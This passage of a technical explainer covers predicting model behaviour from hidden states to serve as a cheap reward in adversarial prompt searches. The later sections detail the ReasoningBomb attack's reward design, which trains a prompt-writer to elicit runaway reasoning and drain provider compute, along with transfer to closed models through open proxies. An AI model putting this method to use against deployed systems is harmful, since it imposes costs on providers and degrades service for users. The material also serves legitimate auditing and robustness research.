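# Predicting a Model's Behaviour from Its Hidden States as a Cheap Reward in Adversarial Search

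## What is a surrogate reward, and why would a search need one?

An adversarial search is an automated search for inputs that make a model, called the target model, misbehave. A program proposes an input, runs the target model on it, scores the result, and bases its next proposals on the inputs that scored best. Often the program uses another language model to propose inputs and trains it by reinforcement learning, adjusting its weights after each round so that high-scoring inputs become more likely. The score is then the reward. The target behaviour is whatever the search is meant to find or increase in the target model, such as the length of its answers or its readiness to flatter. Direct measurement means running the target model on a candidate input and counting or judging what it does, which can be very slow. A surrogate reward is a score that is faster to compute, which the search maximises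 instead.

Attackers and safety auditors both search for inputs that make a model behave in a particular way. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The attacker looks for short questions that set off enormously long working, because a provider that charges a flat subscription pays for every extra word. Auditors search for failures so that they can find them before users do. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) starts from an auditing tool called Petri, in which one language model plays the user over many turns and another, the judge, scores the conversation for a behaviour such as sycophancy. Both papers replace part of the direct measurement with a score computed from the internal numbers of the target model, or of a model standing in for it.

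A searcher can read those numbers only with white-box access, which includes the model's weights and everything it computes between input and output. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model whose weights are public. With black-box access, a searcher sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as any customer does.

### Reading the prompt is quick, writing the answer is slow

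A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called a hidden state. In the first phase of a request, called prefill, the model calculates the hidden states for all of the prompt's tokens simultaneously (*APT-LLM*, 2025). This pass also yields the first token of the answer. In the next phase, called decoding, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until it emits a special end marker or reaches a limit.

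During decoding, a model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that for each token, the chip must fetch the model's large weight matrices from memory and use them only once, while its arithmetic units sit idle. The model can process a 100-token prompt in one pass through the weights, but generating a 5,000-token answer takes about 5,000 passes.

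This imbalance is common in reasoning models. In *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs*, Arif, Maurya and colleagues (2026) sampled 100,000 items from a public set of reasoning questions and answers. They found that 77% of the prompts had 50 to 150 tokens, while 45% of the responses had more than 5,000. On their machines, decoding took over 99% of the elapsed time for reasoning workloads.

Liu and colleagues write the costs out. Let L be the number of prompt tokens, G the number of generated tokens (working and answer together) and d the length of the hidden-state vector. To leading order,

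- prefill costs L²d + Ld²
- decoding costs GLd + G²d + Gd²

G does not appear in the prefill line, so any score that needs only the prompt's hidden states takes the same compute whether the answer would have run to fifty tokens or fifty thousand. That is what "constant-time" means here, though the term is slightly inaccurate because the compute still rises with L.

A probe is a predictor, much smaller than the model, that is trained to turn the model's hidden states into a score. The model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden-state vector by a separate weight and adds up the results. A shallow network does something similar in two or three stages.

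### The search that slows itself

If the target behaviour is a long answer and the searcher measures it directly, each measurement takes longer as the search succeeds. In an invented example, the model generates 50 tokens a second, and each trial takes another two seconds to write and process the candidate. The searcher has one computer and counts how many trials fit in an hour as the answers grow.

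| Average answer (tokens) | Seconds per trial | Trials in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 20 | 180 |
| 2,900 | 60 | 60 |
| 8,900 | 180 | 20 |
| 17,900 | 360 | 10 |

By the last row, the search has become very effective but extremely slow. If a probe could score each candidate from the prompt pass alone, a trial would take roughly the two seconds of overhead, and the search could run about 1,800 trials an hour.

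Liu and colleagues state the general rule. With a time budget T, a fixed overhead c₀ per trial and a cost κ per token, the number of trials N obeys

N ≤ T / (c₀ + κL(1 + r)),

where r is the average ratio of generated tokens to prompt tokens. As the search succeeds, r goes up and N comes down. The formula charges prompt tokens at the same rate as generated ones, which is unfair to the prompt but hardly matters once answers are long. It also holds κ fixed, although the same paper notes that each new token takes longer as the text behind it grows, so the real slowdown should be somewhat worse.

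On a server with eight A100 graphics processors, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters took 23 seconds to answer the weakest of seven test prompts and 191 seconds to answer the strongest, with a total of about ten minutes for all seven. The prompts were arranged by strength beforehand, so the timings show how running time increases with answer length, but they don't come from an actual search. Providers and experimenters also cap the length of an answer, so the time per trial stops rising once candidates reach the cap.

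Running many candidates in parallel helps, but memory limits how many can run at once. Each unfinished answer needs memory for its cache, the stored intermediate results reused in decoding, and longer answers take up more memory and hold it longer. When Arif and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests on one processor from 1,000 to 10,000, the cache filled almost at once, and the server had to suspend requests and later redo part of their work.

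Audits need a lot of compute for a different reason. A sycophantic reply need not be longer than an honest one, so success does not slow the search down. According to Jao and Lampinen, the limit on an audit is the number of branches multiplied by the number of turns and by the compute a large judge model needs to read each transcript. Their probe replaces the judge in ranking branches during the search. The target model still has to write a reply at every turn, so the probe skips less of the work than a length predictor, which avoids generating the answer at all.

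### When the target is closed

Reading hidden states requires white-box access, which an attacker usually lacks for a commercial model. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the closed target like any subscriber and can also run open models on private hardware. The attacker runs the whole search on an open model and sends only the finished prompts to the target. This works to the extent that the two models respond alike, which has to be measured.

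Carrying prompts over in this way is one form of transfer, which means using something obtained from one model on another. A searcher could also transfer a probe by applying it to prompts for a model it was never fitted to. A third option is to transfer labels. Jao and Lampinen take transcripts and judge scores from a smaller model, run the transcripts through the target model to get its hidden states, and fit a new probe to predict the scores from those states. Evidence that prompts transfer doesn't show that probes or labels also do. The source model is the one that supplied the hidden states or transcripts used to fit a probe, and it may or may not be the target.

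Using an open proxy model solves the problem of access, but not the problem of how much time and compute each trial takes. Liu and colleagues make this point about CatAttack, an earlier method that tests its inputs on a proxy model. The searcher still has to wait for the proxy to finish its answer, and the wait grows as the inputs improve.

### Earlier stand-ins

Most of the early work comes from attacks on image classifiers, where a slight change to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) recount in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* that the earliest black-box attacks worked out the change on a substitute network, but it often failed to work on the target. Attackers then turned to services that reveal a score for each possible label, and used many queries to estimate which change would help. Estimating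 this directly takes more queries as the number of pixels grows, so the query count became the new bottleneck.

One remedy was to learn the reward from past queries. *CORRATTACK* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) divided the image into blocks, used the results of past queries to predict how much altering each block would achieve, and used the next query on the block with the greatest expected improvement. It also discarded old observations, because the effect of altering a block changes as the image around it changes. This was an early response to what later sections call drift, a gap between the surrogate reward and the target behaviour that grows as a search proceeds.

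Lord and colleagues went back to substitute networks and combined them with queries. They used the substitute to choose a direction in which to change the image, and the target's own scores to decide whether to keep the change. Against one standard classifier, the median attack needed 6 queries and 99.9% of attacks succeeded. When they allowed only the substitute's best guess at each step, success dropped to 58.55%, and to 38.25% against another classifier. The substitute's guesses were very useful but quite often wrong, and the method tolerated the errors because it checked every step on the target, which a search that uses only a surrogate reward does not do.

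Jao and Lampinen describe a 2022 system by Perez and colleagues in which one language model wrote test prompts and a trained classifier flagged the target model's bad replies. The classifier meant that people didn't have to read the replies, but the target model still had to write every one.

The closest precedent for a probe that predicts behaviour without generating the answer is probably the value network in AlphaGo, a Go program. Earlier programs judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with fast, rough moves and averaging the results. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the value network to predict the winner from the position in a single pass. It came close to the accuracy of playouts made with their strongest move-choosing network while using 15,000 times less computation. They still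 kept playouts. The version that averaged the network's predictions with the results of fast playouts won at least 95% of its games against the variants that used other mixtures or left a component out. DeepMind dropped playouts only in AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which it presented 21 months later (DeepMind, 2017).

### How well does the score follow the behaviour?

Liu and colleagues prove that constant-time feedback keeps the number of trials in a search from falling as answers get longer. If each score takes a fixed time, the number of trials is the time budget T divided by the sum of that time and the overhead. The proof covers only the number of trials. The theorem's conditions include a correlation between score and behaviour, but no step of the argument uses it, so the count would also hold for random scores produced in constant time. Whether the extra trials are worth having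 depends on how closely the surrogate reward follows the direct measurement, which researchers usually report as a correlation.

Take five invented prompts, with lengths in thousands of tokens.

| Prompt | Predicted length | Measured length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The predictions average 3 and the measurements average 4. For each prompt, the prediction's difference from 3 is multiplied by the measurement's difference from 4. The products are 6, 2, 0, 5 and 2, which add up to 15. The squared differences add up to 10 for one set and 40 for the other, and dividing 15 by √(10 × 40) = 20 gives a correlation of 0.75. Doubling every prediction would leave it at 0.75, so a high Pearson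 correlation does not mean that the predicted lengths are right.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, not their sizes. The predictor ranks the prompts A, B, C, D, E from shortest to longest, and the true order is A, B, C, E, D. Spearman's version applies Pearson's formula to the ranks and gives 0.9. Kendall's version subtracts the number of wrongly ordered pairs from the number of correctly ordered pairs and divides by the total. The predictor orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and one wrongly, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Some papers report only the share of pairs in the right order, which is 90% here and would average 50% for random guessing.

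The unexpected length at D alone lowers Pearson's figure. Taking the logarithm of every length, which shrinks large values, raises that figure to about 0.92 and leaves the rank figures unchanged. Order matters more for a search that only has to choose between candidates. But even with a rank correlation of 0.9, the error that matters most to such a search can remain. If the search kept only the top-scoring prompt, it would keep E and discard D, which is nearly twice as long.

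All of this assumes that the five prompts are held-out data, meaning they weren't used to fit the probe. A linear probe has one adjustable weight for each number in the hidden state, typically thousands, so it can normally fit any five lengths exactly. If it had been fitted to these five prompts, its correlation on them would be 1 even if the lengths were random.

AlphaGo's value network had a milder form of this problem. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete games, in which neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same final result. The network memorised outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on held-out ones. They then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and trained it again on those. The training error rose to 0.226, and the held-out error fell to 0.234.

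## What can be predicted from a model's hidden states before it answers?

A probe can serve as a surrogate reward only if hidden states differ between prompts that will trigger the target behaviour and those that won't. Researchers usually read the state at the last token of the prompt. In these models, the state at each token depends only on that token and those before it, so the last token's state is the first that can reflect the whole prompt.

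Most of the evidence concerns the length of answers, because companies that run language models already wanted to predict it. A server keeps fewer users waiting if it first takes the requests that will get short answers, but it doesn't know in advance which those are. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work on this problem. SSJF, a 2024 scheduler, used a small text model to estimate the answer's length from the prompt. LTR, from the same year, used one only to rank requests, since a queue needs only an order. TRAIL (2025) instead used the hidden states of the model that was going to answer. *LEAP* (2026) gives two reasons for doing so. The model has to process the prompt anyway, and its hidden state reflects both the prompt and the model itself. A separate text model receives only the prompt, and different models can answer the same question at very different lengths.

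Only measurement can show whether a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt contain an estimate of its answer's length. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that a model that can determine when to emit its end marker must carry signals about the eventual length in its internal states. But the model could detect the end only when it gets there, without having estimated the length at the start.

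### Answer length at the end of the prompt

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested this with linear probes on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven sets of prompts. In two sets, the model has to count up or down between zero and a given number, which fixes the length of the answer. The other five contain school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), problems that require long reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k) and trivia (TriviaQA).

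The researchers counted the tokens in the model's answer to each prompt. They joined the last prompt token's hidden states from every layer into one vector and fitted a probe to predict the count from it. They then compared the probe's mean absolute error on held-out data with the error from always guessing the median length of the held-out answers. No other constant guess has a lower mean absolute error, and computing the median from the held-out answers gave this baseline an advantage over the probe.

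The probe had a lower error than the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For counting down, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B was off by 5.3 tokens and the constant by 150.2. The gain was much smaller on the natural-language datasets. The table gives the probe's error divided by the constant's, so 1 would mean no gain.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts-1k | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
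| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.84 | not run |

Some of the information about answer length in the state at the end of the prompt is also easy to get without the model, because long questions and questions with certain words tend to get long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues measured this by fitting a ridge regression, a linear predictor that penalises large weights, to surface features of the text (the prompt's length and its individual words, weighted by how rare they are). A constant prediction was off by 58.7 tokens, the surface features by 50.5 and the probe by 42.3, so the surface features gave half of the probe's gain over the constant (8.2 of 16.4 tokens). Prompt length alone was off by 52.4 tokens and the words alone by 52.0, so the two kinds of feature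 largely overlap.

The text can probably supply more than half. The model computes its hidden state from the prompt, so a good enough reader of the prompt could in principle recover everything in that state, and counting words is a very crude way of reading. The comparison shows that length is easier to extract from this model's hidden state than from a word count. It covers one model and one dataset, and the share could be quite different for others.

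### The noise ceiling

Some of the remaining error arises because models normally choose each token partly at random. The same question can get a short answer one time and a long one the next, even though the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same. Suppose that five answers to one question run to 80, 90, 100, 130 and 200 tokens. A predictor that uses only the prompt has to give one number for all five. The median, 100, gives the smallest average error, which is 32 tokens, so even a perfect probe would be off by that much. This kind of limit is called a noise ceiling.

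To estimate the limit for GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each of the 1,319 test questions ten times. The length of each answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. This figure is slightly too high because nine answers give only a rough estimate of the median. Comparing each answer with the median of all ten gave 30.0 tokens, which is too low because that median includes the answer itself. The true limit lies between these two figures.

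| Predictor (Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K) | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
| Surface features of the prompt | 50.5 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |
| Best possible from the prompt | between 30.0 and 34.8 |

The probe's error is 1.22 to 1.41 times the lowest possible error. If the lowest possible error is 34.8, the probe achieves 69% of the possible reduction in error from a constant prediction, and the surface features achieve 34%. If it is 30.0, the probe achieves about 57%.

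The ceiling depends on how the model picks its tokens, and it disappears if the model always takes the most likely one. It applies to predictions about single answers. If a searcher cares instead about a prompt's average answer length, the same probe should correlate better with that average than with the length of any one answer, because the average varies less.

Rare, very long answers are harder to predict. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that output lengths have a heavy tail, with most moderate and a few enormous. It therefore represents each request by a distribution of lengths and schedules it by an average that is raised when the tail is heavy. A probe that outputs one typical length can't distinguish between two prompts that have the same typical length but differ greatly in how often they trigger a runaway answer.

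The experiment by Merzouk and colleagues also excluded runaway answers. They stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens and discarded those that had not finished. On Llama, this removed under 0.5% of the GSM8K answers but 31% to 37.5% of the OpenThoughts-1k answers. The discarded answers would be the most relevant ones for a search for long output, and they note that their results don't address whether a model's states can predict an overrun.

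### Longer answers from reasoning models

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, predicted how many reasoning tokens a model would write, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They tested QwQ-32B and several smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For each question in the MATH dataset, they took the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning. They fitted a linear probe to 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The predicted and actual numbers correlated at over 0.8 for every model, and at 0.84 in the example they highlight. The correlation rose towards the later layers.

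These figures are hard to compare with the error ratios above. For bell-shaped data, a predictor with correlation r has an error of √(1 − r²) times that of a constant prediction, so a correlation of 0.84 would correspond to a ratio of about 0.54. The ratios of 0.57 to 0.88 would correspond to correlations between about 0.82 and 0.47. Lengths are not bell-shaped, so this conversion is rough, but it puts the result for reasoning models slightly above the best of the earlier results.

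The reason for the 0.84 is less clear, because Sheng and colleagues report no baseline from the text alone. MATH sorts its questions into five levels of difficulty, and the models reason for longer on the harder levels. A probe that detected only difficulty might do quite well, and so might a predictor based on word counts, if hard questions tend to use different words. It is also unclear whether the lengths were averaged. The researchers sampled eight answers per question, and averaging their lengths would remove much of the random variation, but the paper describes averaging only for accuracy.

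They also took 100 everyday questions and used a published attack to alter a copy of each so that it would provoke excessive reasoning. The probe predicted much longer reasoning for the altered copies. This is encouraging for a search because the predictions moved in the right direction on prompts unlike the training questions. The test doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, or whether the probe could rank one altered question above another.

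### Other behaviours, and how much the text explains

Researchers have also tried to predict behaviours other than length from a prompt, and there too a probe may only be detecting properties of the text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by using a second model as the baseline. A probe fitted to a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would derail its answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of case, so guessing gives 0.5.) An identical probe fitted to a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced such answers reached 0.72. The small model's states could only reflect the prompts, which were more ambiguous when they led to derailment. About three-fifths of the large model's improvement over guessing was therefore available from a model without the behaviour. The paper adds that part of the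 remaining gap may come from the larger model representing the prompt in more detail.

*Why2Speak* (2026) predicts whether a model will decide to intervene or hold back. Probes beat a word-based classifier only modestly before the model reasons but substantially afterwards, which suggests that much of the decision forms during the reasoning. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter series of baselines, the last of which adds the question's subject and a human annotator's judgement of its difficulty.

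The form of the probe can also matter. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts whether a model will get a question right. For a 20-billion-parameter model set to reason at length, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a shallow network reached 0.76. AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs that the predictor ranks correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. A weak result from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information, although the network had little or no advantage when the model gave ordinary, shorter answers.

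Hidden states seem to contain only coarse information about what a model will write. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict the exact tokens that a model would write next when continuing ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The outline of an answer may be easier to predict than its wording. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the average hidden state of the coming answer from the states of the prompt, then applies probes fitted to real answers. This method predicted behaviour better than probing the prompt directly in all four groups tested, though some of the gains were small.

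### Reading on into the answer

*OUTLETS* (2026) distinguishes static predictions, made once at the end of the prompt, from dynamic ones, which a server updates as the answer grows. Only dynamic predictions can account for how the answer develops, but they require part of the answer and so are no longer constant-time.

Merzouk and colleagues measured how much reading the hidden states during the answer improves on the estimate made at the end of the prompt. They fitted another probe to the states at every position in the answer to predict how many tokens remained, and compared it with a countdown that starts from the prompt-end estimate and subtracts one for each token. The new probe was better by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations, worse by more than a token in five, and about the same in two. On Llama with GSM8K, the probe's error was 36.6 tokens and the countdown's was 44.0.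 For some datasets, then, the hidden states at the end of the prompt already contain nearly everything a linear probe can find about the answer's length.

To check that the per-position probe's accuracy did not come just from having thousands of weights, the researchers trained copies of it on shuffled targets, which no longer matched the hidden states. On Llama with GSM8K, these copies were off by 66.5 and 67.6 tokens when scored against the true counts, while the properly trained probe was off by 34.5 in the same run and the constant by 70.2. The probe's accuracy therefore depends on a real link between states and lengths. The copy with an error of 67.6 had its targets shuffled only within each answer, so it could still learn each answer's average remaining length. It learned this about as well as possible but barely beat the constant, so most of the real probe's advantage must come from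 tracking how far along the answer is.

They then tested whether a probe fitted to one dataset works on another. A probe passed if its error was below that of a constant guess tailored to the new dataset. Probes fitted to natural-language data passed in 29 of 44 cases, and probes fitted to the counting tasks passed in 2 of 28. Both of those 2 were fitted to counting up and tested on counting down. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that this is because length in the counting tasks depends on a single number in the prompt, so a probe can succeed by using anything in the hidden state that goes with that number. A probe fitted to natural questions, in their view, has to find something that works across many kinds of prompt.

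Even the better group failed in a third of cases. On Llama, a probe fitted to OpenThoughts-1k was off by 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, where the constant was off by 70.2. These failures matter for a search, which tends to produce prompts unlike those the probe was fitted to. The test is stricter than a search requires, because a probe that overestimated every length by 100 tokens would fail it and still rank the prompts perfectly. But the test doesn't show that the failing probes ranked the prompts correctly.

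Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they go back on something. In Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K, the probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average at this word, against a fall of 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. The model's hidden states may encode the extra work ahead, or the probe may just have learned that "Wait" usually has a lot of text after it. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. All 55 occurrences were also in answers where the probe was generally inaccurate. In one example, the prediction jumped from 71 to 277 tokens with about 800 still to come.

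### Progress and outcome in long reasoning

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether linear probes could predict how far a model was through its reasoning. They divided each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and trained the probes to identify which part a token came from. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe on Qwen3-4B was right 35.9% of the time on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the range it was trained on, and 21.2% of the time on longer ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 13.1% on the longer traces.

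The researchers warn that the probes may partly be reading the token's position, which would explain the drop. No training trace is longer than 16,000 tokens, so token 8,000 is always at or past the halfway mark in those traces. In the longer traces, it is always before halfway. A probe that treats position as progress would therefore be wrong on the traces that a search for long reasoning is trying to produce. The measure of progress is also noisy. When the researchers restarted a model several times from the same partial trace, it finished at different lengths, so the same point represented different amounts of progress. Other features of a trace are easier to recover. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), probes that predict how important a reasoning step is beat all the surface features combined by a large margin.

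Researchers have also used a model's reasoning to predict properties of its final answer other than length. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which probes on hidden states detected hallucinations (invented facts) and mathematical errors. It also cites work by Ashok and May that predicted a model's later behaviour from the prompt alone. The paper itself tests, in seven reasoning models, whether hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning can be used to predict a harmful final answer or, for mathematics, a wrong one.

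For harmful answers, where Chrabąszcz and colleagues read the states made a large difference. A probe that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 92.5% when it kept the highest value of each of its internal features over the whole text (max-pooling). Single-token readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale of 0 to 1. These results count less than they seem to against the earlier findings that rely on the last token of the prompt, because those probes were fitted and used at the same fixed point, while many of the last-token probes here were fitted to one kind of text and used on another. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues fitted the last-token probe to the model's own reasoning, it did much better, scoring between 71% and 93% depending on the model.

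Mathematical errors were harder to predict. Max-pooled probes scored 66% to 76% on MATH and 31% to 76% on GSM8K, where a score below 50% means the probe ranked the answers the wrong way round. The researchers improved on this with a second classifier, which looks at how the probe's output changes during the reasoning. On mathematics, it came near its best performance after the first 5% of the reasoning, but for harmful answers it kept improving throughout. A searcher might therefore get most of the benefit from a short stretch of reasoning when looking for mathematical errors, but need nearly all of it when looking for harmful answers. The classifier's score also fell by 18.7 points when the researchers trained it on MATH and used it on GSM8K, compared with 3.3 points in the opposite direction.

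### Probes as judges

Many behaviours can't be measured by counting, so measuring them directly relies on a judge. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared their probes with three language models that read the reasoning as text and predicted whether the final answer would be harmful. These judges scored between 66.0% and 87.8%, and the max-pooled probes beat the best of them on every model. However, the probes had been trained for the task, while the judges had only been given instructions. The labels also came from a classifier, WildGuard, so the probes were partly learning to reproduce another model's classifications.

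*JudgeBreak* makes a broader comparison, using a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings that include creative writing, summaries and safety. Like the probe of Jao and Lampinen, its probes replace only the judge. It compares them with a GPT-5.4 judge and with reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score answers. Given two texts, probes on Qwen3-32B picked the better one 78.1% of the time on average, against 70.1% for the best reward model or uncoached judge. The probes won only 43 of the 95 settings, so much of their average lead comes from large wins in some areas. On creative writing that experts had rated, the probes reached 96%, while reward models scored 11% to 15% because they usually preferred the worse text.

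These probes had also been fitted to labelled examples. When the researchers optimised the judge's instructions, the gap narrowed on some tasks. Choosing the right layer raised the probes' scores by 8 points on average, and a searcher needs labels to make that choice too. On questions where human annotators disagreed about quality, no method scored above 57%, which is near chance. This is another noise ceiling, caused by the labels, and it could well apply to vague targets such as sycophancy.

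*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asks a model to rate a response and applies a probe to its hidden state at the point where the rating would appear, which gives a finer score than a whole number. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that small models that write poorly still have useful information about quality in their hidden states. If that holds for the behaviours that auditors care about, the probe could run on a much smaller model than the judge it replaces.

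### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can show that information can be extracted from a hidden state without showing that the model uses it. For example, a model might register how hard a question is and choose a method to suit, and the length of the answer might follow from the method. A length probe would work well on this model even though nothing in the model estimated a length. This doesn't matter for ranking a fixed list of prompts, but it does when a search chooses prompts for their scores, because a prompt may then change the features the probe uses without changing what makes the answer long.

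Steering is one way to look for a causal link. It involves adding a vector to the hidden states while the model writes and observing how the output changes. Merzouk and colleagues took the direction their probe had learned on Llama with GSM8K and added it at layer 24, varying its strength and sign. Answers averaged 227 tokens without steering, 155 with the strongest negative steering in the range they selected, and 283 with the strongest positive steering. The effect was erratic at layers 8 and 16. Moderate positive steering shortened answers at layer 8, but the same steering at layer 16 made two-thirds of them reach the token limit. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing the results for all three layers.

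Sheng and colleagues instead found their direction by subtracting the average hidden state for the easiest MATH questions from the average for harder ones. Others had used this method to find a direction for refusing requests. The vectors for the four harder levels pointed in almost the same direction, and they were longer for harder questions. Adding this vector generally lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened it. Part of the effect came from the marker that ends the reasoning, which became less likely when the vector was added. When the researchers changed the marker's likelihood directly, the models often continued until they reached the limit or moved their working into the final answer, so the vector must change more than the marker's likelihood.

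Steering sometimes had unintended effects. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model used 6,998 reasoning tokens without steering and 1,022 with the strongest negative push. Its accuracy fell from 34% to 6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the push probably did other damage besides shortening its reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model reasoned for less time instead of more under the strongest positive push.

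Neither paper steers with a random vector for comparison, so the effects may not be specific to the directions the researchers found. Even a specific effect would show only that steering along the direction can control length. Researchers would have to remove or swap the natural activity along that direction and see whether lengths changed to show that the model relies on it in normal use. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless write that models plan their reasoning in advance. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own results, which seems right on this evidence.

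Models are also bad at writing to a requested length. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the lack of any internal representation of length. That is hard to reconcile with probes that can decode length from hidden states, unless models have the information but make little use of it when asked for a specific length.

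## How is a reward that predicts reasoning length built?

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu et al., ACM CCS 2026) describes a complete surrogate reward of this kind, built to train a model that writes prompts. Liu and colleagues fitted a probe to prompts whose reasoning lengths they had measured, then turned the probe's output into a reward. They left the probe unchanged during the search.

### Fitting the probe

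The source model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the researchers ran it on 1,000 puzzles on a range of topics, written by a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B. They counted the tokens in its reasoning on each puzzle, excluding the final answer, and stopped every run at 16,384 tokens. A puzzle that would have taken 17,000 tokens therefore gets the same label as one that would have run indefinitely, so the probe can't learn to tell them apart.

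They also passed each puzzle through the source model once without generating an answer, and kept the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The model uses this same vector to choose the first token of its answer. Call the vector h(p) and the measured reasoning length L(p), for a prompt p. The probe g is a shallow network that reduces the 5,120 numbers in h(p) to 1,024, then to 512, and then to a single prediction. The researchers adjusted its weights to minimise the average over all the puzzles of

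(g(h(p)) − log(L(p) + 1))²

where log is the natural logarithm. Adding 1 keeps the formula defined when the model does no reasoning at all, since zero has no logarithm.

The network has about 5.8 million weights, and the researchers trained it on 800 of the puzzles, so it could easily have memorised them. To discourage this, they set a random tenth of its internal values to zero at each training step and kept the version with the lowest error on the other 200 puzzles. Because those 200 helped to select the network, they aren't strictly held-out data. Its predictions correlated with the measured lengths at 0.75 on the 800 puzzles and 0.56 on the 200.

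### From a prediction to a reward

Liu and colleagues convert the prediction into a length reward by subtracting one constant and dividing by another:

r_len(p) = (g(h(p)) − 6) / 2

The researchers standardise the prediction using round numbers, chosen to put the rewards in a convenient range, instead of the usual average and standard deviation of the data. A predicted length of about 400 tokens earns 0, and each doubling of the length adds about 0.35. The longest possible label, 16,384 tokens, corresponds to a reward of 1.85.

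The second part of the reward concerns diversity. The search writes candidates in groups of eight, and an embedding model (a separate model that turns a text into a vector, with similar vectors for similar texts) processes each one. The researchers scale every vector to length 1 and call the result e. The similarity of two candidates is then the product e_i · e_j, which is 1 for identical texts. For candidate i, with the sum running over the other seven,

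- average similarity: s_i = (1/7) Σ e_i · e_j
- diversity reward: r_div(p_i) = 1 − s_i
- total reward: R(p_i) = r_len(p_i) + w · r_div(p_i)

where w sets how much diversity counts. Without this term, the searches tended to settle on nearly identical prompts. But it also means that the total is no longer purely a prediction of length. If w is 1, a candidate whose average similarity to the others is 0.35 lower gains as much as one whose predicted reasoning is twice as long. The term also compares candidates only within their own group, so the search loses nothing by producing the same eight prompts again in the next round.

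The search algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each of the eight totals and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting 6 from every prediction therefore affects only how valid candidates compare with those that break the rules on length or format, which get a total of exactly zero. Dividing by 2 has more effect, because it halves the weight of length relative to diversity.

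The constants can also be used to convert rewards back into tokens. Liu and colleagues ran three searches with different limits on prompt length, and the average length reward ended at about 2.65, 2.80 and 3.46. If they plotted these rewards with the constants above, the predictions correspond to roughly 81,000, 109,000 and 408,000 reasoning tokens. No label was higher than 16,384, so by then the probe was extrapolating far beyond its training data. In a search, the probe only has to rank candidates correctly, but it had no labelled examples from which to learn how to rank prompts in that range.

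### What the logarithm changes

The researchers took logarithms of the reasoning lengths because the lengths have a heavy tail. Suppose that a probe predicts 27,000 tokens for an answer of 30,000, and 1,000 for an answer of 500. The first prediction is 10% too low, while the second is double the true length. In tokens, the squared errors are 9,000,000 and 250,000, so fitting would largely ignore the short answer. In logarithms, they are about 0.01 and 0.48, so the worse prediction counts for more.

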